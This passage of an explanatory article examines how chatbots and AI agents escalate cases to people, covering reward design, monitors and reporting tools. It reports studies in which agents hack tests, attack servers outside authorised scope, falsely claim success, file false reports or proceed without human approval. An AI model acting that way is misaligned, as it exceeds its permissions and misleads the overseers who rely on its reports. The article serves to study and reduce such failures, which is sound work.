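In the example, a minimum is worthwhile if employees correct at least 25% of the added cases, which matches the 75% threshold. They would correct 2% of the cases escalated only to meet the minimum and 35% of the cases that should be escalated.

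Any of these designs can fail if reviewers stop paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls review that has become reflexive "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before a failure gets through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time. Disagreement could also fall because the agent has improved, but that would not explain a falling catch rate on planted errors of constant difficulty. The paper also recommends moving people between tasks and having them work regularly without AI, and it advises against letting anyone give an approval they benefit from.

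## Scoring escalations by whether they were right

A floor or ceiling on the number of escalations counts a question about opening hours the same as a disputed payment. A company can instead judge each escalation afterwards, rewarding the layer for the right ones and penalizing it for the rest. This requires a definition of "right", and there are two reasonable ones, which sometimes give different results.

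### Two definitions of a right escalation

An escalation is right by outcome if the layer's own answer would have been wrong. It is right by expected cost if the layer's chance of error was high enough to justify using the person's time, whether or not its answer would have been wrong. We use *correct escalation* in the expected-cost sense, which is also the basis of the threshold formula.

In the example of 100,000 cases, a layer with no penalty escalates 15,000. All of these escalations are right by expected cost, because the layer's chance of success on each is at most 65%, below the 75% threshold. But the layer would have failed on only 6,500 of them, so a manager who judged by outcome alone would call the other 8,500 needless and might tell the layer to stop making them. Conversely, if the layer escalates a case that it had a 98% chance of getting right, and its answer happens to be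 wrong, the escalation is right by outcome but wrong by expected cost. A layer that escalated all such cases would spend $5 on each to avoid an average of 40 cents in errors.

Scoring by expected cost is fairer, because the layer is judged on what it could have known. But expected cost depends on the probability that an answer is wrong, which nobody can observe. Since an employee can usually see whether an answer was wrong, the company can reward outcomes instead, as long as it sets the rewards so that the layer earns the most, on average, by making correct escalations.

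Judging whether an escalation was right requires knowing what the layer would have answered, so the layer has to record its answer before a person sees the case. If it wrote the answer later, it could copy the employee's or leave something too vague to score. As in an audit, the employee should decide the case before seeing the layer's answer. Where hiding a useful draft every time would waste too much time, the company can hide it in a random share of cases and score only those.

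### A reward that restores the threshold

Suppose the score pays the layer *r* for escalating a case it would have got wrong and charges it *k* for escalating one it would have got right. The score also charges *c_w*, the cost of an error, for a share *f* of the errors among contained cases. If the layer's chance of being right is *p*, then on average

- escalating earns *r* × (1 − *p*) − *k* × *p*
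- keeping the case earns −*f* × *c_w* × (1 − *p*).

Escalating is better when

*p* < (*r* + *f* × *c_w*) / (*r* + *f* × *c_w* + *k*).

Suppose an error costs $20, the charge for a needless escalation is $5, and one error in five is discovered. With no reward, the threshold is 4/9, or 44%, and the layer escalates only the 5,000 hardest cases. A reward of $11 raises the threshold to 15/20, or 75%, which minimises the company's costs.

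If *k* equals the cost of the person's time, *c_l*, the reward that gives the right threshold is

*r* = (1 − *f*) × *c_w* − *c_l*.

This is the part of an error's cost that the score would otherwise leave out, minus the cost of the person's time. With this reward, the layer gains as much from escalating a case as the company does. On a case with a 65% chance of success, the layer on average earns 60 cents by escalating and loses $1.40 by keeping the case, so it gains $2 by escalating. The company also gains $2, because it spends $5 to avoid $7 of errors.

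If every error came to light, the formula would give a reward of −$5, and the layer would lose $5 for each escalation, right or wrong. This is the undistorted score described earlier. A positive reward is needed only when fewer than 75% of errors come to light.

Multiplying the charge for each reported error by 1 / *f*, the correction mentioned earlier, would make it $100 and also give a 75% threshold. This table shows how the two methods differ when the company is wrong about *f*.

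| Share of errors that actually come to light | Threshold with an $11 reward | Threshold with a $100 charge per error found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | The layer never escalates |
| 15% | 74% | 67% |
| 20% | 75% | 75% |
| 28% | 77% | 82% |
| 40% | 79% | 88% |

In the earlier example, an audit of 400 contained cases could only place *f* between 0.15 and 0.28. Over that range, the reward keeps the threshold within about two points of the right value, while the larger charge moves it by as much as eight. The first row matters most, because customers who believe a wrong answer never report it. A charge for reported errors can't teach a layer to escalate these cases, however large it is, but the reward can, because the company gives it for cases that an employee has handled.

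### Exams that leave room for "I don't know"

Exam boards have dealt with a similar problem, which also affects tests of language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep stating plausible falsehoods partly because most tests reward guessing, giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They prove that under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

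Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One admits that it doesn't know the rest, and the other guesses and gets ten more right. If only correct answers earn points, the guesser scores 70 and the other model 60, even though the guesser also gave 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks grade in this all-or-nothing way, including SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software pass a set of tests. They argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

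They propose stating a confidence level *t* in each question and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" scores zero. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper lists two, apparently a slip). A model with a chance *p* of being right therefore averages *p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) points by answering, which is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. In the example of the two models, the honest one still scores 60 and the guesser falls to −20.

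The threshold is the same as the company's because the stakes are the same. A right answer from the layer saves $5 of an employee's time, and a wrong one costs $15 more than escalating would have. The scores of +1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for escalating are these amounts in units of $5. In an exam, the marker knows the answer to every question and can penalize every mistake, so *f* is 1 and abstaining needs no reward.

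Some national exams in India deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT and GRE used to. Those exams tell candidates the rule, and Kalai and colleagues want language-model tests to do the same. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under a harsh penalty and a bold model does better under a mild one, so a ranking partly reflects which models' caution happened to match the penalty. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adapt to each one. A company can test its chatbot the same way by running a set of cases with known answers several times, stating a different penalty for errors each time, and checking whether the chatbot becomes more cautious as the penalty rises.

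Kalai and colleagues note that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, and that setting penalties by the harm each error does would be impractical in a general test. This is easier for a company testing its own chatbot, which can set one penalty for giving a wrong opening time and another for wrongly cancelling a booking.

### How eight models decide when to escalate

A score can correct a layer's threshold only if someone first knows the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured it in eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted recorded human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

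Each case came with a hint giving the accuracy of a simple statistical rule on cases of that kind, such as 91% for loan applicants with high credit scores. The model first made a prediction and explained it in a sentence. It then saw this prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate, so the researchers knew its answer even when it escalated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the hint and worked out the level at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

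The table also shows what each threshold would mean in the example of 100,000 cases, if the model had the layer's accuracy and applied the threshold exactly.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Escalations in the example | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 5,000 | $215,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 5,000 | $215,000 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 30,000 | $210,000 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 30,000 | $210,000 |
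| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 50,000 | $270,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 50,000 | $270,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | 100,000 | $500,000 |

A threshold over 100% means that the model would escalate most cases even if the hinted accuracy were 100%. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same developer, have thresholds 38 points apart. A company that replaced one with the other could see its escalations rise tenfold without changing any rule, price or target.

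None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models how to weigh errors against escalations. But the models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, recorded how often each model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had earlier produced the same escalation rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), that figure was higher than the model's actual accuracy.

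Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini behaved as if it were right 80% of the time, and it was right 78% of the time. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one type of loan case and overestimated it by 27 on one type of Wikipedia comment. Such a model would escalate loan cases it could have handled and fail to escalate comments it was getting wrong, while its overall escalation rate looked sensible.

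### Prompting and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the same ratio as $20 to $5. They also let the models reason longer. The table shows how often each model made the choice that minimises expected cost.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint about accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
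| With longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither stating the costs nor allowing longer reasoning helped Qwen3.5-9B much alone. Longer reasoning made its predictions more accurate, but it also escalated less, and the two effects cancelled out. Doing both worked, which suggests that a company should tell its chatbot the costs and let it reason longer about them. The runs with longer reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, against 250 for the others, so their figures are less certain.

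Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases across all four tasks, including the film task, which the training had left out.

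But much of this result depended on the hint. Without it, the trained model was right about 84% of the time on the hotel and loan cases. It made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. When an error is counted as 50 times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 98%, so any estimate in that range leads the model to escalate, which is usually right. When an error is counted as four times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and the same estimates lead it to act on nearly every case. At that ratio it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it the rule but not when it was likely to be wrong, and a chatbot in use rarely gets a reliable hint about that.

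Shaikh reaches the same conclusion by theory, proving that the excess cost depends on how well an agent's estimate of its own success matches reality. In Shaikh's method, the agent learns to make this estimate from past attempts that someone has marked right or wrong. The guaranteed limit on excess cost shrinks with the square root of the number of marked attempts, so halving the limit takes about four times as many attempts. A first trial, in which a small coding model passed tasks to a larger one, confirmed two of the three predictions. Handing over partway through an answer gave better results for the same cost than deciding after the answer was complete, and the estimate became more informative as the answer progressed.

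A company that records the layer's answers before escalating collects such marked attempts. Auditing a sample of cases would add some that the layer was sure about.

### Rewarding agents for stopping

For AI agents that carry out tasks, the equivalent of "I don't know" is to stop and ask. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, use the term "compliance bias" for agents' tendency to proceed, which both training rewards and benchmark scores favour. *AgentAbstain* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether agents stop when they should. Each pair of tasks contains two slightly different versions of a legitimate task, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should stop. An agent that always proceeds or always stops therefore fails half the tasks. The benchmark covers eight kinds of situation, including ambiguous requests, conflicting constraints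 and broken tools. In some, the reason to stop is present before the agent starts, and in others it appears only partway through.

Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has been making wider use of graders that check how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These programs, which score the agent's attempts in training, also reward it for correctly identifying a broken task and for asking or stopping safely.

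A small reward for stopping can be enough when a task is hopeless. If an agent earns one point for a solution and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one, continuing earns 0.001 points on average, so even a reward of 0.01 makes stopping the better choice. But if the agent has a 30% chance of passing the test by cheating, continuing earns 0.3 points on average, and a reward of 0.01 for stopping is too small. Rewarding safe stops therefore works much better when the grader can also spot cheating.

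OpenAI has since published results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In a new test modelled on the July break-in, agents face very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could easily attack a nearby server that is off limits. According to OpenAI, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a simpler test, in which a task needs a search tool that doesn't work. It reports that, at the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to admit the problem in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

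These results fit the idea that rewarding safe stops works, but it's unclear how much the graders contributed because OpenAI also changed other parts of training, including the data. The hacking test also counts only one kind of mistake, so an agent that gave up on every hard task would score 0% too. In its written reasoning during the test, Astra often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible, and it may have stopped partly because it suspected a test. OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

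Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the July break-in, is more critical. In comments quoted by the publication Transformer, he said that when specific misbehaviours fell from a high rate to nearly zero, it looked like "whack-a-mole", with the underlying drives still in place. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) partly supports this worry. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software suppliers outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, it attacked them in 2 of 500.

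In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. A score that rewarded only asking would have counted these cases as successes, so the grader also has to check that the agent waited for a person's answer. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior.

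Besides training, instructions about when to ask can help. In other tests, using simulated workplace software, OpenAI gave its models a policy stating which actions need the user's approval. This cut the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Models can also lose their willingness to stop as they become more persistent. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI reports that earlier models returned to the user when they hit a restriction, while a newer one often kept looking for a way round it.

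### When failing pays

Rewarding a layer for escalating its failures gives it an incentive to fail. With the $11 reward, it earns $11 for escalating a case if its recorded answer is wrong and loses $5 if the answer is right. If it wrote wrong answers to all 100,000 cases and escalated them, it would score $1.1 million, while the company paid employees $500,000 to do all the work. This is the cobra effect again, and a vendor paid on the same terms would earn more from a worse chatbot. Training reinforces behavior that scores well, which here includes giving a wrong answer and then escalating the case.

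A layer gains *r* + *k* by failing on a case it escalates, which equals (1 − *f*) × *c_w* when the company sets the reward by the formula above. This gain is the part of an error's cost that the score leaves out, $16 in the example, and it disappears if the score charges for every error. The safest way to train a layer is therefore on past cases with known answers, where the company can charge $20 for every wrong answer the layer keeps and $5 for every escalation.

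Live cases are harder. The company could charge for the errors found in an audited sample, scaled up to all contained cases, which would make *f* equal to 1 on average. But with 400 audited cases out of 95,000, the total charge would have a margin of error of about ±$56,000. That is several times the $20,000 that the $3 penalty costs the company, so a vendor's monthly fee would depend mostly on chance.

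A smaller reward also reduces the gain from failing. With no reward and a charge of $1.33 for each needless escalation, that gain drops from $16 to $1.33, and the threshold is still 75%. But the threshold then depends heavily on *f*, falling to 69% if 15% of errors come to light and rising to 81% if 28% do. The layer also never escalates the kinds of error that nobody reports.

A company that wants the larger reward can score the answers for accuracy and use the reward only to train the decision to escalate. This is easiest when one program answers and another decides whether to escalate. If one model does both, recording its answer before it decides whether to escalate gives little protection, because the model may already expect to escalate the case. The company should then keep testing the model on a fixed set of past cases.

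### Escalating too much

Rewards for escalation could also flood employees with cases, so the charge for needless escalations matters as much as the reward. With an $11 reward and a charge of only $2, the threshold in the example rises to 88%, and the layer escalates 30,000 cases instead of 15,000. With a charge of $1, the threshold rises to 94%, and the layer escalates 50,000. Without any charge, the layer would do best to escalate every case it wasn't certain about.

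The company can change both amounts when employees are busy. With the $3 of queueing delay from the earlier example, the formula gives a reward and a charge of $8 each, and the threshold falls to 60%.

Some escalations shouldn't carry the charge. If a customer asks for a person and gets one, charging the layer $5 because its own answer was right would penalise it for doing what the customer asked. The same goes for cases that the company always wants a person to decide, such as threats.

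### When nobody knows whether the layer was right

The score relies on the employee's answer, but employees make mistakes too. Suppose they mark one in ten of the layer's right answers as wrong and one in ten of its wrong answers as right. The layer then sometimes wrongly gets or misses the reward. With the $11 reward and $5 charge, the threshold becomes 80% instead of 75%, so the layer escalates a little too often. A company that knows these error rates, for instance from planted cases, can correct for them by raising the reward to $13 and the charge to $7.

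Sometimes there is no answer to compare with, because the customer left before the employee finished or the effect of the decision will take months to appear. The company can then score the escalation by the layer's failure rate on that kind of case, which it knows from audits and earlier corrections. If the layer fails on 35% of billing disputes, each escalated dispute earns 35% of the $11 reward minus 65% of the $5 charge, or 60 cents. This comes close to judging by expected cost, and the layer can't raise its score by failing on a single case. But an easy dispute earns the same as a hard one, so the layer no longer learns from the score to tell them apart.

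The same problem is worse when AI agents work on hard tasks. If developers deliberately break a training task, for example by removing a file, they know that stopping is right. But for the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the July break-in, nobody could be sure that a solution existed, so a grader could not tell whether an agent had stopped too early. For such tasks, developers can set the reward according to how much further effort is worth. They can also heavily penalize leaving the permitted environment, which a grader can detect whether or not the task has a solution.

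## Keeping other routes to a person open

Quotas and rewards are meant to improve the automated layer's choice of cases to escalate, but the layer still chooses. A company can also let others start an escalation. Customers can ask for a person through a control that the chatbot doesn't run, workers who supervise the chatbot can take over, and a separate program can raise an alarm. The agent can report a problem through a tool that doesn't affect its score. Each route weakens the first of the four conditions, that the layer decides what people see, so penalizing the layer's own escalations hides fewer failures.

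Every route still misses some failures, and pressure to contain cases can narrow it too.

| Who starts the escalation | Failures this route misses | How a target can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Wrong answers that customers believe | The company hides the button or asks questions first |
| A supervising worker | Mistakes in chats the worker isn't watching | The worker earns nothing extra for taking over |
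| The agent, through a reporting tool | Mistakes the agent doesn't recognise | The score counts a reported case as a failure |
| A separate monitor | Quick mistakes that look like normal work | The company sets the alarm to go off rarely |

### Requests from customers

A button that puts the double-charged customer in the queue for an employee would work even though the chatbot failed to recognise her request. If ordinary program code runs the button, retraining the chatbot or rewriting its instructions cannot weaken the button.

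The button can save a company money even if, as managers may object, some customers press it before trying the chatbot. In the earlier example, the $3 penalty leaves 9,500 failures among 95,000 contained cases. Suppose that 40% of the customers with a wrong answer press the button, and so do 4% of the other 85,500. Employees would handle 7,220 more cases at a cost of $36,100 and prevent errors that would have cost $76,000. The button would pay for itself until about 13% of the customers with a correct answer pressed it.

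The other 5,700 failures would stay hidden, including those where the customer believes the wrong answer, so the company also needs a person or system to monitor the conversations.

### Supervising workers at Alibaba

In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba tested such an arrangement on Taobao, its online marketplace. The experiment involved 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent on routine chats while handling their other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 worked without the agent. Routine chats made up 5.8% of the total.

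One program checked for questions the agent couldn't handle, and another checked for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubtful. Either could pass the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over unprompted. The worker then finished the chat.

On routine chats, the agent shortened conversations by about 15% and lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same problem within seven days did not clearly change, although a second analysis, by hour instead of by day, found a rise of 2.5 percentage points. The supervising workers' other chats became slightly shorter, and customers' ratings of those chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers switched away from the chats less often.

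The results differed sharply by who or what had started the escalation. The table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish. Wang and colleagues read their logarithmic estimates of chat length directly as percentages, which is misleading for large changes, so the table gives converted figures. For chats without an escalation, for example, they report a 64.6% reduction in length, but the estimate amounts to 48%.

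| What started the escalation | Share of supervised chats | Chat length | Repeat contact within seven days | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, because the question was beyond the agent | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Program, because the customer seemed frustrated | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervising worker | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, on weak evidence | Down 0.52 |
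| Nothing, because the agent finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers made up for the agent's technical limits, though this took some extra time. They did less well when the customer was already frustrated by the time of the handover. These handovers came late in the chat, which is one sign of a layer that holds cases back. Workers also put in less effort after them, sending an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after other handovers, and were less likely to offer a solution or look for information. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers give up on chats that seem beyond saving.

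Only the assignment of workers was random, so the comparisons by trigger are weaker. Wang and colleagues matched chats on factors such as the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's record. Chats in which the customer later lost patience may still have been harder in ways the first message did not show, and part of the 0.93-point drop may come from that. By the same reasoning, the chats that the agent finished alone should have been easier, since nothing in them had set off an alarm, yet their ratings fell almost as much. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's manner, because repeat contact did not rise, but some of those customers may have given up rather than contact support again.

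Alibaba did not vary a containment target, so the experiment cannot show whether pressure to contain chats would have delayed the alarms or kept workers from stepping in. It also did not treat a customer's request for a person as a separate trigger. However, its pay scheme may have discouraged the workers supervising the agent from taking over chats. Alibaba paid them by the number of routine chats, whether the agent or the worker finished the chat, so workers spent time on a takeover without earning anything extra. They still took over 12% of the chats unprompted, and might have taken over more, or sooner, if Alibaba had paid for their time.

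### A reporting tool for the agent

An AI agent on a long task may be the only one able to notice that the task is broken. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents would report such a problem if they had a tool for it. She gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some tests rejected valid answers, and others contained wrong reference answers. An agent could *reward hack*, or pass the tests by a shortcut, such as writing the expected answers into its program or editing the test files.

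Gomez compared four set-ups, running each 360 times. The reporting tool sent a structured report to a human reviewer, and the policy was a document listing the forbidden shortcuts.

| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking | Runs in which the agent filed a report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy | 9.7% | No tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

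With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking entirely, and all remaining cases came from two Gemini models. Agents solved about half the problems with or without them, so the reports did not replace work the agents would otherwise have finished. Of 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect.

The agents also left many defects unreported. Gomez monitored them by having another model read their reasoning and code comments. In the 720 runs where agents had the tool, this monitoring identified the defect in 275 runs, and the agents' reports identified it in 73 more. By subtraction, agents filed no report in about 195 runs where their reasoning or comments had identified the defect. A tool for honest reporting can therefore still undercount the problems an agent has met.

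The instructions may account for much of the effect. Agents with the tool read that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", and those with both the tool and the policy also read that "Escalating a task is not considered failing to complete it." Gomez did not test the tool with a neutral description. The nine problems came from one benchmark, and reward hacking without the tool or policy ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% depending on the problem, so different problems could have given quite different results. She also chose models that had cheated in at least 8% of their runs without the tool or policy, and used those same runs as the baseline. Some models probably met that threshold partly by chance, which would slightly exaggerate the drop in cheating once the tool or policy was added.

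Her 2025 study had found a similar effect in a different setting, a simulated blackmail scenario. An escalation channel cut the rate of harmful actions across ten models from 38.73% to 1.21%.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test with a different kind of obstacle in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took solvable programming tasks and broke the environment around them, for example by making the files read-only so that only someone with higher privileges could restore access. Agents almost always had enough evidence to know they were stuck, on average after seven or eight steps. Without an escalation tool, they then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% used up their budget of 80 steps. A tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut that share to 6.7%. It also cut the share of runs in which agents had enough evidence but then tried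 something improper, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, from 3.89% to 0.68%.

The tool also had drawbacks. In ten runs, agents handed over a temporary fault that would have cleared if they had tried again. Nine of these involved one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Chen and colleagues also had a model grade the handover tickets. By its grading, nearly all named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or checked. The person who picks up such a case has to reconstruct part of the work, so the escalation takes more of their time.

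### When training leaves reporting out

Neither study attached a training reward to the agents' choices, so neither shows whether agents keep reporting after training that doesn't reward reporting. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a team of up to nine agents under a deadline. Each agent was credited with the team's total reward. Throughout training, agents almost always refused to take part in harmful acts in three test scenarios. But in two of them, a takeover and a cyberattack, they reported to humans less and less as training went on. In the third, a doctored safety report, reporting dipped and then recovered.

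Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because the training never rewarded it, though they did not test this. The deadline could also have contributed, since writing to a human takes time from work that earns reward. If either explanation is right, leaving reports out of the score is not enough to keep agents reporting. Developers would have to reward justified reports, as OpenAI's newer graders reward agents for stopping safely.

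How a company excludes reported tasks from the score also matters. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks and reports ten of the others as broken. If the score counts those ten as failures, the success rate is 70%. If it leaves them out, the rate rises to 78%, and the agent would raise its score by reporting any task it is less likely to solve than average. A safer rule is to drop a task only after a person confirms the defect, so that a mistaken report counts as a failure and a correct one doesn't affect the score.

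### Alarms from a separate monitor

Some agents don't report failures even when they can. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates ordinary desktop software through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. It failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those failures. The agent could declare a task failed, but it never did so in about 9,100 calls.

CURA is a separate program that monitors an agent for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, unusually long reasoning and phrases like "going in circles", and raises an alarm when enough of them accumulate. The alarm detected 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the agent finished, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. It was weak on quick, quiet failures, which are most like a chatbot's confident wrong answer.

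If an alarm worked equally well on the example's contained cases, it would flag about 4,000 of the 9,500 failures, along with 5,600 cases that the layer had handled correctly. Reviewing them all would cost about $48,000 and prevent about $80,000 in errors. Like an escalation threshold, the alarm has a limit that someone must set, in this case on how many false alarms to accept. When Kumar and colleagues allowed false alarms in up to 20% of successful runs instead of 10%, the alarm caught 56% of failures. A manager who wanted a short queue could lower the limit, so the company needs to record changes to it as carefully as changes to the chatbot's rules.

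A monitor can also prompt the agent instead of alerting a person. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, handed over only 19.7% of the tasks that needed outside help, despite having a tool for doing so. The researchers added a program that recognised patterns of failed attempts and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, the share that the agent handed over rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. Once an automated script had removed the obstacle, the share of tasks completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The agent could still ignore the reminder, and it did not hand over more than half the tasks that needed help.

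### How industry and aviation protect the reporter

Other industries have tried to make it easy and safe for people to raise a problem. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a fault can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if the fault isn't fixed in time. The worker doesn't need permission, and a stopped line is hard for managers to overlook. But a stop reduces output, so a plant manager whose bonus depended on output would have a reason to discourage workers from pulling the cord. The cord works as a safeguard only if the company accepts the stops.

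The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects confidential reports of incidents in American aviation. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), NASA runs it on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots can therefore report their mistakes to an agency that, unlike the FAA, has no power to penalise them.

European law goes further by requiring some reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) uses Regulation 376/2014 as an example of a duty to report that does not punish the reporter. It describes the regulation as combining mandatory and voluntary reporting, removing reporters' identities, and applying a "just culture", which broadly means that people do not face punishment for honest mistakes.

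Existing programmes for AI incidents take reports from humans but not from AI agents, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). Aviation's protections for people who report problems carry over directly to employees who notice that their company's chatbot is failing, but agents need different ones. An agent's nearest equivalent to punishment is a lower training reward, so protecting it means changing the score. Hiding its identity would do little good and would stop the company from checking whether its earlier reports were accurate.

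### Routes that end at another AI agent

An agent can call its reporting tool correctly without any person learning of the problem. Pan's *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent* describes an organisation whose agent opened a support ticket whenever it was unsure. The support team had meanwhile assigned an AI agent to sort tickets. That agent passed hard cases to a specialist agent, which called the original escalation tool when it was unsure. An audit six months later found that no person had handled any of the sampled cases. The article is a personal blog post that doesn't name the organisation, so it only illustrates how such a loop can arise.

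Counting tickets would not have revealed the loop, because the tool created a ticket every time. Pan proposes measuring the *human-touch rate*, the share of escalations in which a person took at least one logged action before the case closed. If an agent opens 500 tickets in a month and employees act on 180 of them, the rate is 36%. A company can also send a test ticket through the route and see who answers.

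Passing a case to another AI model can still help solve it. When CURA's alarm brought in a stronger model, the number of tasks fully solved rose from 290 to 305 of 361. But if nobody reads what the stronger model found, the company learns nothing more about how its agent fails. Counting such transfers as escalations would also make the escalation rate look healthy when no cases were reaching people.

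### False reports

Gomez's agents had nothing to gain from a false report, but those that Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* did. They competed with one another, for instance for attention on social media. Each agent could report rivals for breaking the rules, and any report removed the accused agent from the competition. Half the agents had either been trained on unrelated bad examples, such as insecure code, or been told to win aggressively. The agents trained on bad examples filed false reports in two of the three environments, although nobody had taught them to. In those two environments, well-behaved agents were removed almost as fast as the others.

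In the third environment, agents shared a lake with a limited number of fish. The agents with the bad training mostly filed accurate reports there, because removing a rival that overfished protected their own catch. Whether a reporting route leads to false reports therefore depends partly on what a reporter stands to gain.

Ye and Steinhardt made the system harder to abuse by tracking each agent's reliability over time and penalising repeated false reports more heavily. Their best version removed well-behaved agents half as often as the original when both removed the same share of rule-breakers.

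Penalties for false reports can bring back the escalation penalty that a separate route is meant to avoid. An agent that suspects a test is faulty but isn't certain would score better by staying silent. A company can reduce this risk by letting an agent's reporting record affect only how soon a reviewer reads its next report, not its score. It can also make sure that a report leads only to a check by a person, so that a false report wastes a reviewer's time but can't remove a competitor.

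### Who should own the target

A manager with a containment target can weaken another route to a person without closing it. Suppose that 1,000 of the 12,000 customers who use the chat channel in a month press the button to reach a person, and 10% of them give up while waiting. Employees speak to the other 900. If the manager cuts the staff on that queue until 40% give up, employees speak to only 600. Under the wide definition of containment, customers who give up count as contained, so the rate rises by 2.5 percentage points although the chatbot has not changed.

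Aviation avoids this by keeping airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. A company could do the same by making one manager responsible for the containment target and another for the routes around it, including how the queue is staffed, where the button is placed, the alarm limit and what counts as a completed escalation. The second manager's pay should not depend on containment. She also needs a fixed budget of staff time, because someone who answers only for missed failures would want people to review everything.

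A separate job title doesn't guarantee independence. At U.S. Bank, the chief compliance officer kept the caps on alerts out of a presentation to the chief executive. Reports should therefore go directly to at least one person outside the chain of managers responsible for the target. The owner of the routes also needs the authority to pause the system, since the warning that reached OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 did not stop the run.
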